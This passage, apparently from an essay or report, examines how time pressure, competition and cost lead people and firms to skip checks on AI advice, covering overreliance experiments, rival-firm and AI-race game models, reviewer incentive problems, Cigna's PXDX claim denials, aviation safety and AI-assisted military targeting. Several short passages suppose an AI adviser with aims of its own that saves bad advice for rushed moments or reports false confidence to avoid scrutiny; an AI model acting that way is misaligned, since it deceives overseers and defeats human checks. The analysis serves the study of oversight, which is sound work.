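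The results don't support this. Participants attacked in 95.8% of the justified cases, 1.8% of the unjustified ones and 60.3% of the difficult ones, and the type of scenario is the only factor the paper reports as affecting the attack rate. Participants did feel slightly less responsible when they had the AI or less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their ratings averaged 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it, and 73.3 with 15 seconds and 70.8 with 4. The researchers take the lower ratings as support for the idea that time pressure may lead to overreliance. But the ratings don't measure whether people followed the advice, and the paper doesn't report how often participants agreed with the AI or how often the AI was right. The steady attack rate doesn't rule out overreliance either, because if the AI recommended attacking about as often as holding back, the extra attacks and the extra restraint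 would cancel out.

### Whether the advice or the judgement comes first

Researchers studied how time pressure affects people's use of automation long before current AI systems, and their findings conflicted. In 2008 Rice and colleagues found that people depended more on automation when time was short. Rieger and Manzey (2022) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to screen X-rays of luggage. Rosbach and colleagues cite that experiment as a case of reduced reliance under pressure, whereas Salatino and colleagues cite it for the many incorrect recommendations that participants accepted. Both descriptions could be accurate, since people can use a system less and still accept many of its mistakes. In an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft (2024), people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions caught fewer of the automated adviser's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25.

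Part of the conflict may come from when the advice arrives. Mastrianni and colleagues compare two experiments. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction at the start, and people who had more time moved further away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues showed people the AI's recommendation only after they had given their own answer, and people who had more time were more likely to switch to the AI's answer. In both experiments, hurried people stayed close to their starting point, which psychologists call anchoring. If anchoring is the main mechanism, a deadline makes people follow the AI when its advice comes first and ignore it when their own judgement comes first.

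*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared showing people AI advice before they answer with showing it afterwards. Laypeople recruited online prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens by working through a set of logical rules for each patient. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It scored 70% on its own, with half marks for second-best answers. Some participants saw the advice before answering, some answered first and could then revise, some got a random mixture of the two and some had no AI. Participants under time pressure saw one timer counting down the session and another showing a suggested 60 seconds per patient, which turned red when the time was up.

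In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Those who saw the advice first copied flawed recommendations 51% of the time without timers and 56% with them, but the difference was not significant. But people who had worked against the timers kept up the pace after the timers disappeared, so their blocks without timers were rushed too. For the second experiment, the researchers therefore assigned 316 new participants to work either with or without timers for a full 20 minutes. The table gives the results, first without timers and then with them.

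| Help from the AI | Seconds per patient | Score | Flawed advice copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% | – |
| Advice first | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% |
| Random mixture | 76 → 54 | 73% → 73% | 50% → 44% |

The increase from 41% to 59% is the clearest sign in these experiments that time pressure makes people accept bad advice, and it occurs where anchoring predicts it would. But "flawed" advice includes second-best medicines, so the 59% doesn't measure how often people prescribed something useless.

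The score column shows that the advice helped more under time pressure. People who saw it first lost only three points under pressure, while people without an AI lost 15, so the benefit of the advice grew from 11 points to 23. Someone who scores 51% alone does well to rely on an adviser that scores 70%, even if that means copying more of its mistakes. *The PERFORM Study* found a similar gap among medical residents answering questions in obstetrics and gynaecology. Time limits cut the residents' accuracy from 73.2% to 49.6%, while that of language models fell from 76.9% to 67.5%. The study did not involve advice, but it suggests that deadlines can widen an AI's lead over the person who is supposed to check it. If the AI has aims of its own, though, time pressure makes people depend on it more and leaves them less able to notice those aims.

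Averages also conceal large differences between people. Swaroop and colleagues split their participants into those who copied more flawed advice and those who copied less. Under the timers, the second group scored higher than the AI alone and higher than people without AI. The first group did better than people without AI but no better than the AI. Splitting people by how often they copy mistakes partly guarantees a result like this, but when the researchers sorted people by their first ten minutes, the pattern was still there in the last ten. Some people apparently do check under pressure. Personality questionnaires gave only weak hints about who they were. (People who answered first and saw the advice afterwards copied less of the flawed advice but took 14 seconds longer per patient under pressure, a cost for any design that makes people think before they accept.)

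For a recent master's thesis, *Under Pressure*, van Rossum (2025) asked 74 people to judge patterns resembling QR codes. Their advice came from an AI or a human and was right 60% or 80% of the time. When people had enough time, they tended to disagree with the less accurate AI. Time pressure weakened that tendency but didn't make people rely more on the more accurate AI. This suggests that a deadline makes people worse at telling good advisers from bad ones, more than it makes them follow advice in general. The study was small, and its task has little to do with anyone's work.

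### High stakes are a separate pressure

Grave decisions often come with short deadlines. The main experiment in *Raising the Stakes: Performance Pressure Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) doesn't show whether high stakes make people check AI advice carefully enough to offset the hurry, because participants had no time limit. In the experiment, 85 crowdworkers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their minds. Some got fixed pay, and others lost part of a bonus for each mistake, either 80 cents or 10 cents depending on the review.

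Workers with 80 cents at stake were more likely than workers on fixed pay to switch to the AI's answer when it was right, and they resisted wrong answers just as well. Workers with 10 cents at stake gave in to wrong answers more often than those on fixed pay. All of these effects were tiny. Overall accuracy was 48% to 49% whatever the pay, no better than tossing a coin, so it is hard to say that decisions improved. In a second experiment, which added explanations of the AI's verdicts, workers with 10 cents at stake again resisted wrong answers less well than those on fixed pay.

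Haduong and Smith acknowledge that the effects were mixed where the stakes were low. They also suggest that money and time pressure together might help more than either does alone, but neither of their experiments had a time limit. The two pressures may work differently, because money can give people a reason to check the advice while a time limit takes away the time they need to do so.

In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), a different paper with the same main title, participants deliberated for longer when the stakes were higher, but they didn't become significantly better at telling good advice from bad. If anything, they tended to defer more to wrong advice. In general, people who took longer were better at sticking to a correct answer when the AI was wrong, though they also rejected more good advice. The benefit of taking longer seemed to weaken when the stakes were raised. People can spend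 extra time worrying or rereading the AI's answer without doing anything that would reveal an error.

### How far the laboratory carries over

Laboratory tasks may produce some of the overreliance that researchers then measure. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues point out that participants in these studies often do 20 to 50 similar tasks in a row, which could make them careless. They asked 47 people to guess occupations from 50 short biographies, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Each set of five biographies contained exactly one wrong prediction, so the researchers could track how reliance changed. As the task went on, participants spent less time on each biography, and their rate of agreement with the AI's wrong predictions rose by about 1.5 percentage points with each set.

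To test whether tedium was the cause, Zhang and colleagues had half of the participants do the sets one at a time, at least an hour apart. These participants didn't rely on the AI less, and on one analysis they relied on it more. Some complained about the number of sessions, so the short sessions may have been just as tiresome as the long one. Or people may come to trust an AI more the longer they use it. Zhang and colleagues leave the question open, and their sample of 47 participants was probably too small to settle it.

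If repetition makes people careless, as they suspect, the effect on real decisions depends on the job. A nurse who handles a stream of alerts, or the office with 1,000 recommendations a day, does work much like a long series of laboratory tasks. The same carelessness would appear there, and the experiments may describe those workplaces fairly well. Results from the fiftieth biography are weak evidence about how an officer would respond to the only attack warning of a career.

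The time limits in these experiments also differ from those in many workplaces. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists rarely face a countdown for each image. They have a pile of specimens to get through, and they can move time between the easy cases and the hard ones. Most of these experiments shorten the time for each decision, whereas many workplaces raise the number of decisions per hour. Swaroop and colleagues combined elements of both, and their participants sped up even though there was no direct penalty for running over the suggested time.

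The alien puzzles also differ from the sepsis case because they contain everything needed to solve them, so a participant with more time can always find the right answer. The doctor can't, because the laboratory results don't exist yet. Laboratory experiments therefore measure what people do when they could check the advice but are rushed, not what they do when no check could finish in time and refusing the advice may be no safer than following it.

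The best-supported finding is that short deadlines make people worse at working alone and, when the AI's advice comes first, bring their answers closer to it. The effect was large among laypeople solving puzzles and small among pathologists. Nobody has established that time pressure makes professionals accept wrong advice more often. Of the experiments described here, only the one with pathologists compared how often this happened with and without a deadline, and 38 cases are too few to settle the question. None of these experiments varied the time available to people taking advice from a language model, although many professionals now get this kind of advice.

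The advisers in these experiments also gave wrong advice regardless of who was in a hurry. Mastrianni and colleagues came closest to testing a deliberately misleading adviser, because they placed the wrong recommendations in borderline cases to make them believable. Even then, most of the clinicians who went wrong had already made up their minds. A harder test would be an adviser that saved its bad advice for moments when people had no time to think. The experiment would need to concentrate the wrong answers in the hurried trials and give participants good reason to trust the AI until then.

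## Why competitors skip checks they could afford

The volunteers in those experiments worked under time limits that somebody else had set. Companies often put time pressure on one another. A company may have the time and money to check the AI advice it uses and still stop checking, because a rival that doesn't check is faster or cheaper.

### A game with two rivals

Two companies, A and B, sell the same service and use AI advice to run it. Each can check the advice before acting on it or skip the check. The table gives invented yearly profits in millions of dollars, with A's profit first.

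| | B checks | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A checks | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| A skips | 14, 4 | 6, 6 |

If B checks, A earns $10 million a year by checking and $14 million by skipping. If B skips, A earns $4 million by checking and $6 million by skipping. A does better by skipping whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs, so both skip and earn $6 million each. They would have earned $10 million each if both had checked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies have the time and money to check, but neither manager is making a mistake by skipping, because a manager who checked while the other company skipped would cost her company $2 million a year.

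Now suppose that skipping brings a penalty, f, which could be a fine, a lawsuit or lost customers. If the rival checks, skipping earns 14 − f instead of 10, so it is the better choice when f is below 4. If the rival skips, skipping earns 6 − f instead of 4, so it is the better choice when f is below 2. Both companies therefore skip when f is below 2. When f is above 4, both check and neither incurs the penalty. When f is between 2 and 4, one company skips and the other checks, but the payoffs don't determine which.

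At f = 3, the company that skips earns 11 and the one that checks earns 4, which is less than the 6 it earned when there was no penalty and both skipped. A penalty that is too small can therefore leave the careful company worse off than no penalty.

### What skipping costs the company that does it

The size of f depends partly on who pays for the errors. If a skipped check does $20 million of harm to customers in an average year, a company that had to pay for all of it would have an f of 20 and would check. If customers can prove only a tenth of the harm, f is 2. Both companies check only if the one that skips can expect to pay for more than a fifth of the harm.

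Companies also have less reason to check when errors take years to show. A company that discounts the future at 10% a year treats a $10 million bill due in ten years as about $3.9 million today, which is just too little to make both companies check. The manager who skipped the check may also have changed jobs by the time the bill arrives.

Customers, insurers and inspectors can penalise a company for skipping a check, even without evidence of an error, if they can see whether the check took place. If they see only a signed approval, they can't tell a careful company from a rival that skips checks, so the careful company can't charge more for its care.

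Rivals who compete every year can also punish each other for skipping checks. Suppose that B checks until it discovers that A has been skipping, and from then on skips too. If B finds out after one year, A gains $4 million once and loses $4 million in every later year, so A can't expect to profit from skipping if there is at least a 50% chance each year that the rivalry will continue for another. If B needs five years to find out, that chance has to be at least 87%. Companies that expect one big contest to settle the winner have little reason to keep checking.

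### A race with one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a contest, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a number μ. Each team then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

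In the model, a successful project is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to each other team. The number e, called enmity, runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, where s is the safety level that all the teams have settled on. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and disaster follows half the time, while five teams choose 0.2 and disaster follows 80% of the time.

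The paper also solves the case where each team knows only its own capability and the case where each team knows every team's capability. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ = 2. At that value, luck in capability can matter twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
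|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity lowers the risk in every row. Having fewer teams also lowers it, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than to beat one.

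Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know their own strength or their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to make up for it. A leading team that can see its rivals cuts precautions when the runner-up is close. Without this information, teams lack both of these reasons to cut precautions.

In this model, a team that wins the race by skipping precautions loses everything if a disaster follows, yet teams still skip them. A disaster also harms every other team, however careful they were. If a careful team loses the race, its caution has only let a less careful team carry out the project.

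Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes a single finish line and a single winner, and its results depend heavily on that. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies entering a market late can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and that some economists think this often outweighs the advantage of being first. They also note that AI development may have no endpoint, only a continuing effort to stay ahead. Rivals in a continuing contest still have a reason to hurry, but they can also retaliate against each other, which the teams in the model cannot do.

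### Cheap work and expensive checks

The temptation to skip checks may grow as AI gets cheaper. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the cost of automating a task as falling exponentially as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience and on how long feedback takes to arrive. In their account, early commercial uses such as chat, images and short pieces of code caught on because people could check the output in seconds. As AI systems take on longer tasks, more work enters what they call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where it is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A company that deploys unchecked work in this zone keeps the gains, while others bear most of the hidden risk.

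In a hypothetical case, an AI does a job for $40 and checking it takes $30 of a person's time, so a checked job costs $70. After the AI's cost has halved three times, an unchecked job costs $5 and a checked one $35. A company that checks used to charge 75% more than a rival that doesn't, and now has to charge seven times as much. But the difference is still $30, and customers who can see the check and think it is worth more than that will keep paying for it. Falling AI costs hurt the company that checks mainly when customers can't see the check or when the errors harm someone else.

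When work gets cheaper, there also tends to be more of it. Skipping the check saves $30,000 on 1,000 jobs and $300,000 on 10,000 jobs, so the temptation to skip it grows even though the saving per job stays the same.

Catalini and colleagues expect the supply of good checkers to shrink as well. Beginners become experts by doing routine work, and if AI does that work, fewer people will acquire the judgement that checking requires. Experts also record what they know in data that trains the systems replacing them. The paper mainly proposes public investment in the means of verification, and liability rules that make companies pay for rare, severe harms.

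This theory has a very broad reach, but it depends entirely on the assumption that checking will remain limited by human time. That assumption may not hold in software, where programs can do much of the testing.

### Paying reviewers to find rare errors

Even when a company wants to check AI advice, getting its reviewers to do so becomes harder as the AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. When errors are rare, reviewers spend effort on output that is almost always right, so the pay needed to keep them checking rises sharply.

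Suppose a proper check catches every error and takes effort that a reviewer values at $5. Her employer can't see whether she checks, so it pays her a bonus for each item that turns out to be right. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, she collects the bonus on 90% of items without checking. Checking would earn her the bonus on the other 10%, so it is worth her effort only if the bonus exceeds $50 per item. That threshold rises to $500 at an error rate of 1%, and to $5,000 at 0.1%.

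The employer may then decide to skip the check. If an undetected error costs $1 million and the AI errs 0.1% of the time, a check that takes $5 of effort prevents an average loss of $1,000, but the employer would have to pay a $5,000 bonus to get it. According to Wharton's summary, rational leaders in this position may put off adopting the better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

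Changing how a bonus depends on accuracy doesn't remove the problem. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that when pay rises in proportion to the number of right answers, the pay needed for a given level of effort grows at least as fast as one divided by the error rate. The minimum growth they prove is slower when they allow any payment rule that depends on accuracy, including spot checks on random items and bonuses for agreeing with other reviewers, but the pay needed still rises without limit as errors become rarer.

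The proof assumes that pay can't fall below zero. If the employer could fine the reviewer more than $5,000 for each missed error, she would check everything and, if her checks were perfect, never be fined. Few people would take that job, especially since real checks miss some errors. The model also leaves out professional pride and fear of disgrace, which must keep many reviewers checking. Wharton's summary says that professional norms alone are not enough when the AI rarely fails, but it gives no evidence on how much they help.

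Yin and colleagues propose that employers make the AI give a wrong answer on a small share of items and pay reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. If 5% of items contain a planted error, a bonus just over $100 is enough to make the $5 check worthwhile. The bonuses cost the employer about $5 per item on average, however good the AI becomes. This works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones and don't learn to look only for planted ones.

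Some evidence suggests that people make less effort as the AI improves. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a description of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. Recruiters with a high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with a lower-quality AI or none. Dell'Acqua's explanation, as reported by Harvard's D3 Institute, is that a better AI gives people less rational incentive to make an effort themselves. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that workers may misjudge how capable the AI is, so a better AI may not improve their joint result.

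American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a survey in which 230 US bank professionals named the human factor that most threatened their AI safety arrangements. Reviewers deferring to the AI came first with 34%, and badly aligned incentives came second with 27%. The survey collected opinions about risk and did not count missed errors.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Cost pressure can lead companies to rush checks even when there is no emergency, as the US health insurer Cigna shows. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on its PXDX system, which compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for that diagnosis. When the two don't match, the system marks the claim for refusal and a company doctor signs the denial. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in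 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time for all 300,000. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who put the pace at 50 claims in ten seconds. PXDX is more than a decade old and, by this description, works from a list rather than anything like a language model. But as with AI advice, software recommends and a person formally decides. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Patients received letters with a doctor's name on them, but couldn't tell from the letters that, as former employees described it, the doctor hadn't opened their file.

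These claims were not urgent, since Cigna says the reviews take place after the patient has had the test or treatment. Former executives say the motive was money. A full review by a nurse and a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests, so Cigna had been paying many small claims without looking at them. Alan Muney, the doctor who helped create PXDX, said reviewing each rejection by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors.

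Cigna skipped the check both before and after it introduced the list, but the cost of mistakes shifted from the company to patients when it went from paying small claims unread to refusing them unread. In 2014, Cigna officials calculated that adding a nerve-damage test to the list would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Ten minutes of a doctor's time, at an assumed $150 an hour, would have cost $25. If ten minutes is enough for an adequate check, Cigna could have afforded one. If an adequate check requires the full process, at several hundred dollars, the company couldn't have justified it for claims this small, and had to choose between wrongly paying some claims and wrongly denying others.

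Cigna rarely had to pay for wrongly denied claims because few patients appealed. It estimated that 5% would appeal a PXDX denial. At that rate, an insurer that wrongly refused 100 claims of $300 each and lost every appeal would pay $1,500 and keep $28,500. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who wasn't involved in building PXDX, described the reasoning: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?" According to federal data cited by PBS, customers across the industry appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021. The patient in ProPublica's main example, himself a doctor, needed seven months and an outside reviewer to get a $350 blood test paid for.

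Nobody outside Cigna knows how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. In a letter that ProPublica later quoted, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then a committee chair in the US House of Representatives, pointed out that about 80% of another kind of denial, refusals to approve care in advance, were overturned on appeal. She said that similar rates for PXDX would mean patients were paying for care their contracts covered. People presumably appeal when they have a strong case, so the 80% figure is weak evidence about the denials nobody contested.

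Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. The Hospitalist reports that Cigna also called a lawsuit over the system "highly questionable". Former doctors at the company told ProPublica that the figures in the records represent denials.

Muney said he had built a system similar to Cigna's at UnitedHealthcare, a competitor, and other executives said such systems existed across the industry. An insurer that read every file would have had to charge higher premiums for a difference few customers could see when they chose a plan. But the records don't show that a competitor forced Cigna to adopt its system, and an insurer with no rivals would save the same money.

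### From adviser to agent

Competition may also remove the human decision. Some people hoped to keep AI safe by building only "tool" AIs, which advise while people act. In a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that "agent" AIs, which act for themselves, would outcompete them. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person, so it wins wherever speed or volume is worth money. It also learns better, because it can choose which data to gather and which calculations to run, and it sees the results of its actions.

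If an AI takes one second to produce a recommendation and a person takes ten minutes to check it, making the AI ten times faster only shortens the process from 601 seconds to just over 600. Going much faster requires shortening or removing the check. A rival that removes it can act about 600 times while a company that keeps it acts once. Automated trading is one example.

The pressure to skip checks also exists where speed isn't the goal. In American Banker's article, Patrick Hall of George Washington University imagines an AI that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. The bank might have done better without the AI, and Hall thinks the people promoting it are tempted not to mention the 11 hours. "There's always a commercial incentive to get rid of the human in the loop," he says. If Anyone Builds It similarly argues that AI companies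 build agents because customers want them and because it makes business sense.

An AI adviser can become an agent without anyone announcing it. A company can keep a person who approves every action but let the time per approval shrink to a second or two, as Cigna's records describe. As far as checking goes, the result is much the same as if the AI had acted alone.

Branwen argues convincingly that competition pushes firms to skip human checks, but less convincingly about how far this will go. The need for speed removes a check only where being slower loses the business. A bank can let software settle small payments and still have a person examine each large loan, since an hour's delay costs little compared with a bad loan. AI agents and advisers may also specialise in different tasks. Current AI systems get much of their ability from being trained to predict existing data, and that ability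 is as useful to an adviser as to an agent.

### Industries where rivals kept checking

Competition doesn't always lead companies to skip checks. Drug companies, for example, test their medicines before selling them. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that companies in established industries lose money when their products are unsafe. Customers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages, and regulators can fine a company or keep its product off the market. In the two-company game, these losses push f above 4.

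They treat careful AI development as the same kind of problem as the two-company game, and ask what makes it rational to cooperate. Cooperating here means keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, which companies can do while competing on everything else. A company should cooperate when it expects a higher payoff from cooperating than from cutting corners, given its estimate of the chance that its rival will cooperate too. Five things favor cooperation: more trust that the rival will cooperate, a larger gain when both do, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a worse outcome when both cut corners.

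With the original profits in the table, trusting a rival to check doesn't help, because skipping is more profitable whatever the rival does. A company gains 4 by skipping if its rival checks and 2 if its rival skips. But suppose customers punish a company that stands out as careless, so that skipping alone costs $5 million in lost business, but nobody stands out when both skip. The lone skipper now earns 9, less than the 10 it would earn by checking. If p is the chance that the rival checks, checking earns an average of 10p + 4(1 − p) and skipping earns 9p + 6(1 − p), so checking is better when p is above two thirds. Both companies will check if each is confident enough that the other will, and both will skip if they aren't. In such a market, it helps a great deal for rivals to show each other their checks.

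Armstrong and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know how strong their rivals are. This need not conflict with the proposal from Askell and colleagues, who mostly want companies to learn how careful their rivals are. A company could publish its testing procedures without revealing how close its next product is. In practice the two kinds of information are hard to separate, since a report on how a new system was tested also reveals that the system exists. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

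Cooperation seems to work better when someone can enforce it. Askell and colleagues compare two industry schemes in the United States. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. One possible reason is its agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor the institute's programme and impose real sanctions.

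Aviation is the best-known example of rivals who kept checking. Aircraft makers and airlines compete hard, and flying has been partly automated for decades. Will Hunt interviewed experts from across the industry for *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), a report from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. He found limited evidence of a race to the bottom over AI and some evidence of a long, slow race to the top. Gupta (2020), summarising the report, notes that it favours trying AI first in uses such as maintenance and route planning, and later in flight control. He also stresses that aviation trade depends on countries accepting one another's safety approvals. A manufacturer that lost a regulator's confidence could therefore lose foreign customers too.

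The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) describes how the airline industry finds problems before they cause accidents. Aviation workers can report problems anonymously and without punishment, and safety scientists pool the reports to look for early signs of trouble. The risk of dying as a passenger on a US airline is now less than 1 in 98 million. The promise not to punish is compatible with the argument for a penalty, because a regulator can impose a heavy penalty on an airline that stops looking for cracks while the airline still encourages its mechanics to admit when they miss one.

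Airlines meet the conditions in the game unusually well. When an aircraft crashes, the airline loses its own aircraft and crew as well as its passengers, the news spreads worldwide within hours, and official investigators publish the cause. Passengers can't judge an aircraft's software, but they don't need to, because a regulator has to approve the design before the aircraft can carry paying passengers.

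The arrangement still failed badly once in recent memory. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. US House investigators concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with a new Airbus model had led Boeing to cut corners, and that the regulator had left too much of the checking to Boeing itself. Aviation errors are highly visible and the penalties were enormous, but the penalties came only after the deaths. Competition affected safety where outsiders had stopped doing their own checks.

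Skipping a check also sometimes does no harm. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an experiment in which people made less effort when an AI's prediction was confident. The best policy it identified lets the AI decide those cases alone and gives the uncertain ones to people, who also see the AI's prediction. A company that drops its checks on confident cases may therefore be following good practice, and its rivals would do well to copy it. This works only if the AI's confidence is a fair guide to its accuracy. An AI with aims of its own could report high confidence in the advice it didn't want anyone to check.

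### Where penalties stop working

Whether rivals keep checking seems to depend most on whether an outsider can see the check and withhold something the company needs. Aviation regulators can withhold permission to fly. Cigna's customers and regulators could see a doctor's signature, and that seems to have satisfied them for more than a decade. It also matters who bears the harm from errors, but Boeing's losses came too late to save anyone, and the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race cut their precautions even though they would share fully in the disaster.

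A company can't pay for damage beyond what it owns, which limits how much liability can deter it. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The average harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose only its assets, so its expected loss is at most $10 million a year. A $50 million check that prevented the damage would be worthwhile for society but not for the company. Askell and colleagues raise this problem for catastrophic failures, and add that customers and regulators struggle to judge how safe an AI system is. A company can also move to a country with looser rules.

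A penalty for errors works worst when an AI adviser behaves well until a sufficiently important decision. Until then, a company that checks everything and one that checks nothing have the same clean record, but the second has lower costs, so investors and customers who judge by results will favour it. In the game, f then stays at or near zero until the failure, and both companies skip checks. Only a penalty for failing to check could change this, and somebody would have to impose it on a company whose AI had never been wrong.

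## Military targeting in Gaza and Iran

An armed force faces few consequences for skipping a check on AI advice. A company that does so may lose customers or a lawsuit, but when an armed force bombs the wrong building, most of the harm falls on people who were never its customers and will rarely get a case to court. The force also largely controls what outsiders learn about the mistake, and its officers believe that every hour of delay helps the enemy. Israel's war in Gaza and the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 are the best-documented cases of AI advice under these conditions, but neither government has published its records, and most of the detail comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

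### From detection to strike

US officers learn to attack a moving target in six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a drone operator notices a truck that may be carrying a missile launcher. Analysts identify and locate it, then keep it in view while a commander decides whether to attack it and with which weapon. After the strike, analysts judge what the weapon hit. If the truck can reach a tunnel in ten minutes, every step before the strike has to fit within that time.

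Buildings go through a slower process, according to former US military leaders interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Analysts choose these "deliberate" targets in advance, using satellite images and other intelligence. Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, keeps them on lists that have grown over decades. Military lawyers can scrutinise these lists. Reviewers check the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they usually ask for a closer look with software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel.

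US doctrine also separates vetting from validation. In vetting, analysts ask whether the intelligence about a target is accurate. In validation, officers ask whether attacking the target would be lawful and would serve the commander's purpose. A lawyer can make no mistake in validation and still approve a strike on a school if the record describes it as a naval base. Vetting would reveal the error, but it is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation.

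AI mostly shortens the steps before the commander's decision. Software can search images for vehicles, merge reports from different sensors, summarise documents, draft a target list and suggest weapons. AI shortens the check only if somebody uses it for checking. If preparing a target takes three hours and checking it takes one, the check is a quarter of the work. If software cuts the preparation to three minutes, the check becomes 95% of the work, and a commander who wants to go even faster can save much time only by shortening the check.

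### Deciding faster than the enemy

Military writers usually credit John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, with the idea that fast decisions are a weapon, which he developed from the 1970s onwards. Boyd described a fight as two opponents who each repeat a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. If one side gets through its loop faster, the other keeps responding to a situation that has already changed, so its decisions are wrong as well as late. US officials now call the goal "decision advantage", and the Department of War puts the same idea more bluntly when it claims that "speed wins".

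The argument for speed is convincing for a fight between aircraft or a hunt for missile launchers. A launcher that escapes may fire on a city, so a slow check can also lead to deaths. Speed helps much less against a building, which can't react or move away. Boyd also gave the most weight to orientation, the step in which people make sense of what they observe. Acting sooner doesn't help someone who has misunderstood the situation.

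In 2024, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-assisted targeting software. In exercises, about 20 people using it had matched a targeting staff of some 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps wanted to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to attack or dismiss. With 20 people, that leaves 72 seconds of one person's time per decision, assuming nobody does anything else. That is enough for some decisions, but not enough to check independently whether a record is true.

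A side that believes in decision advantage also finds it hard to slow down alone, because it can't see how carefully its enemy checks AI advice and can't reward an enemy for checking carefully. The companies in the two-company game could at least watch each other over several years and retaliate.

### Lavender and the 20-second approval

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described an AI system called Lavender in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza told him that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

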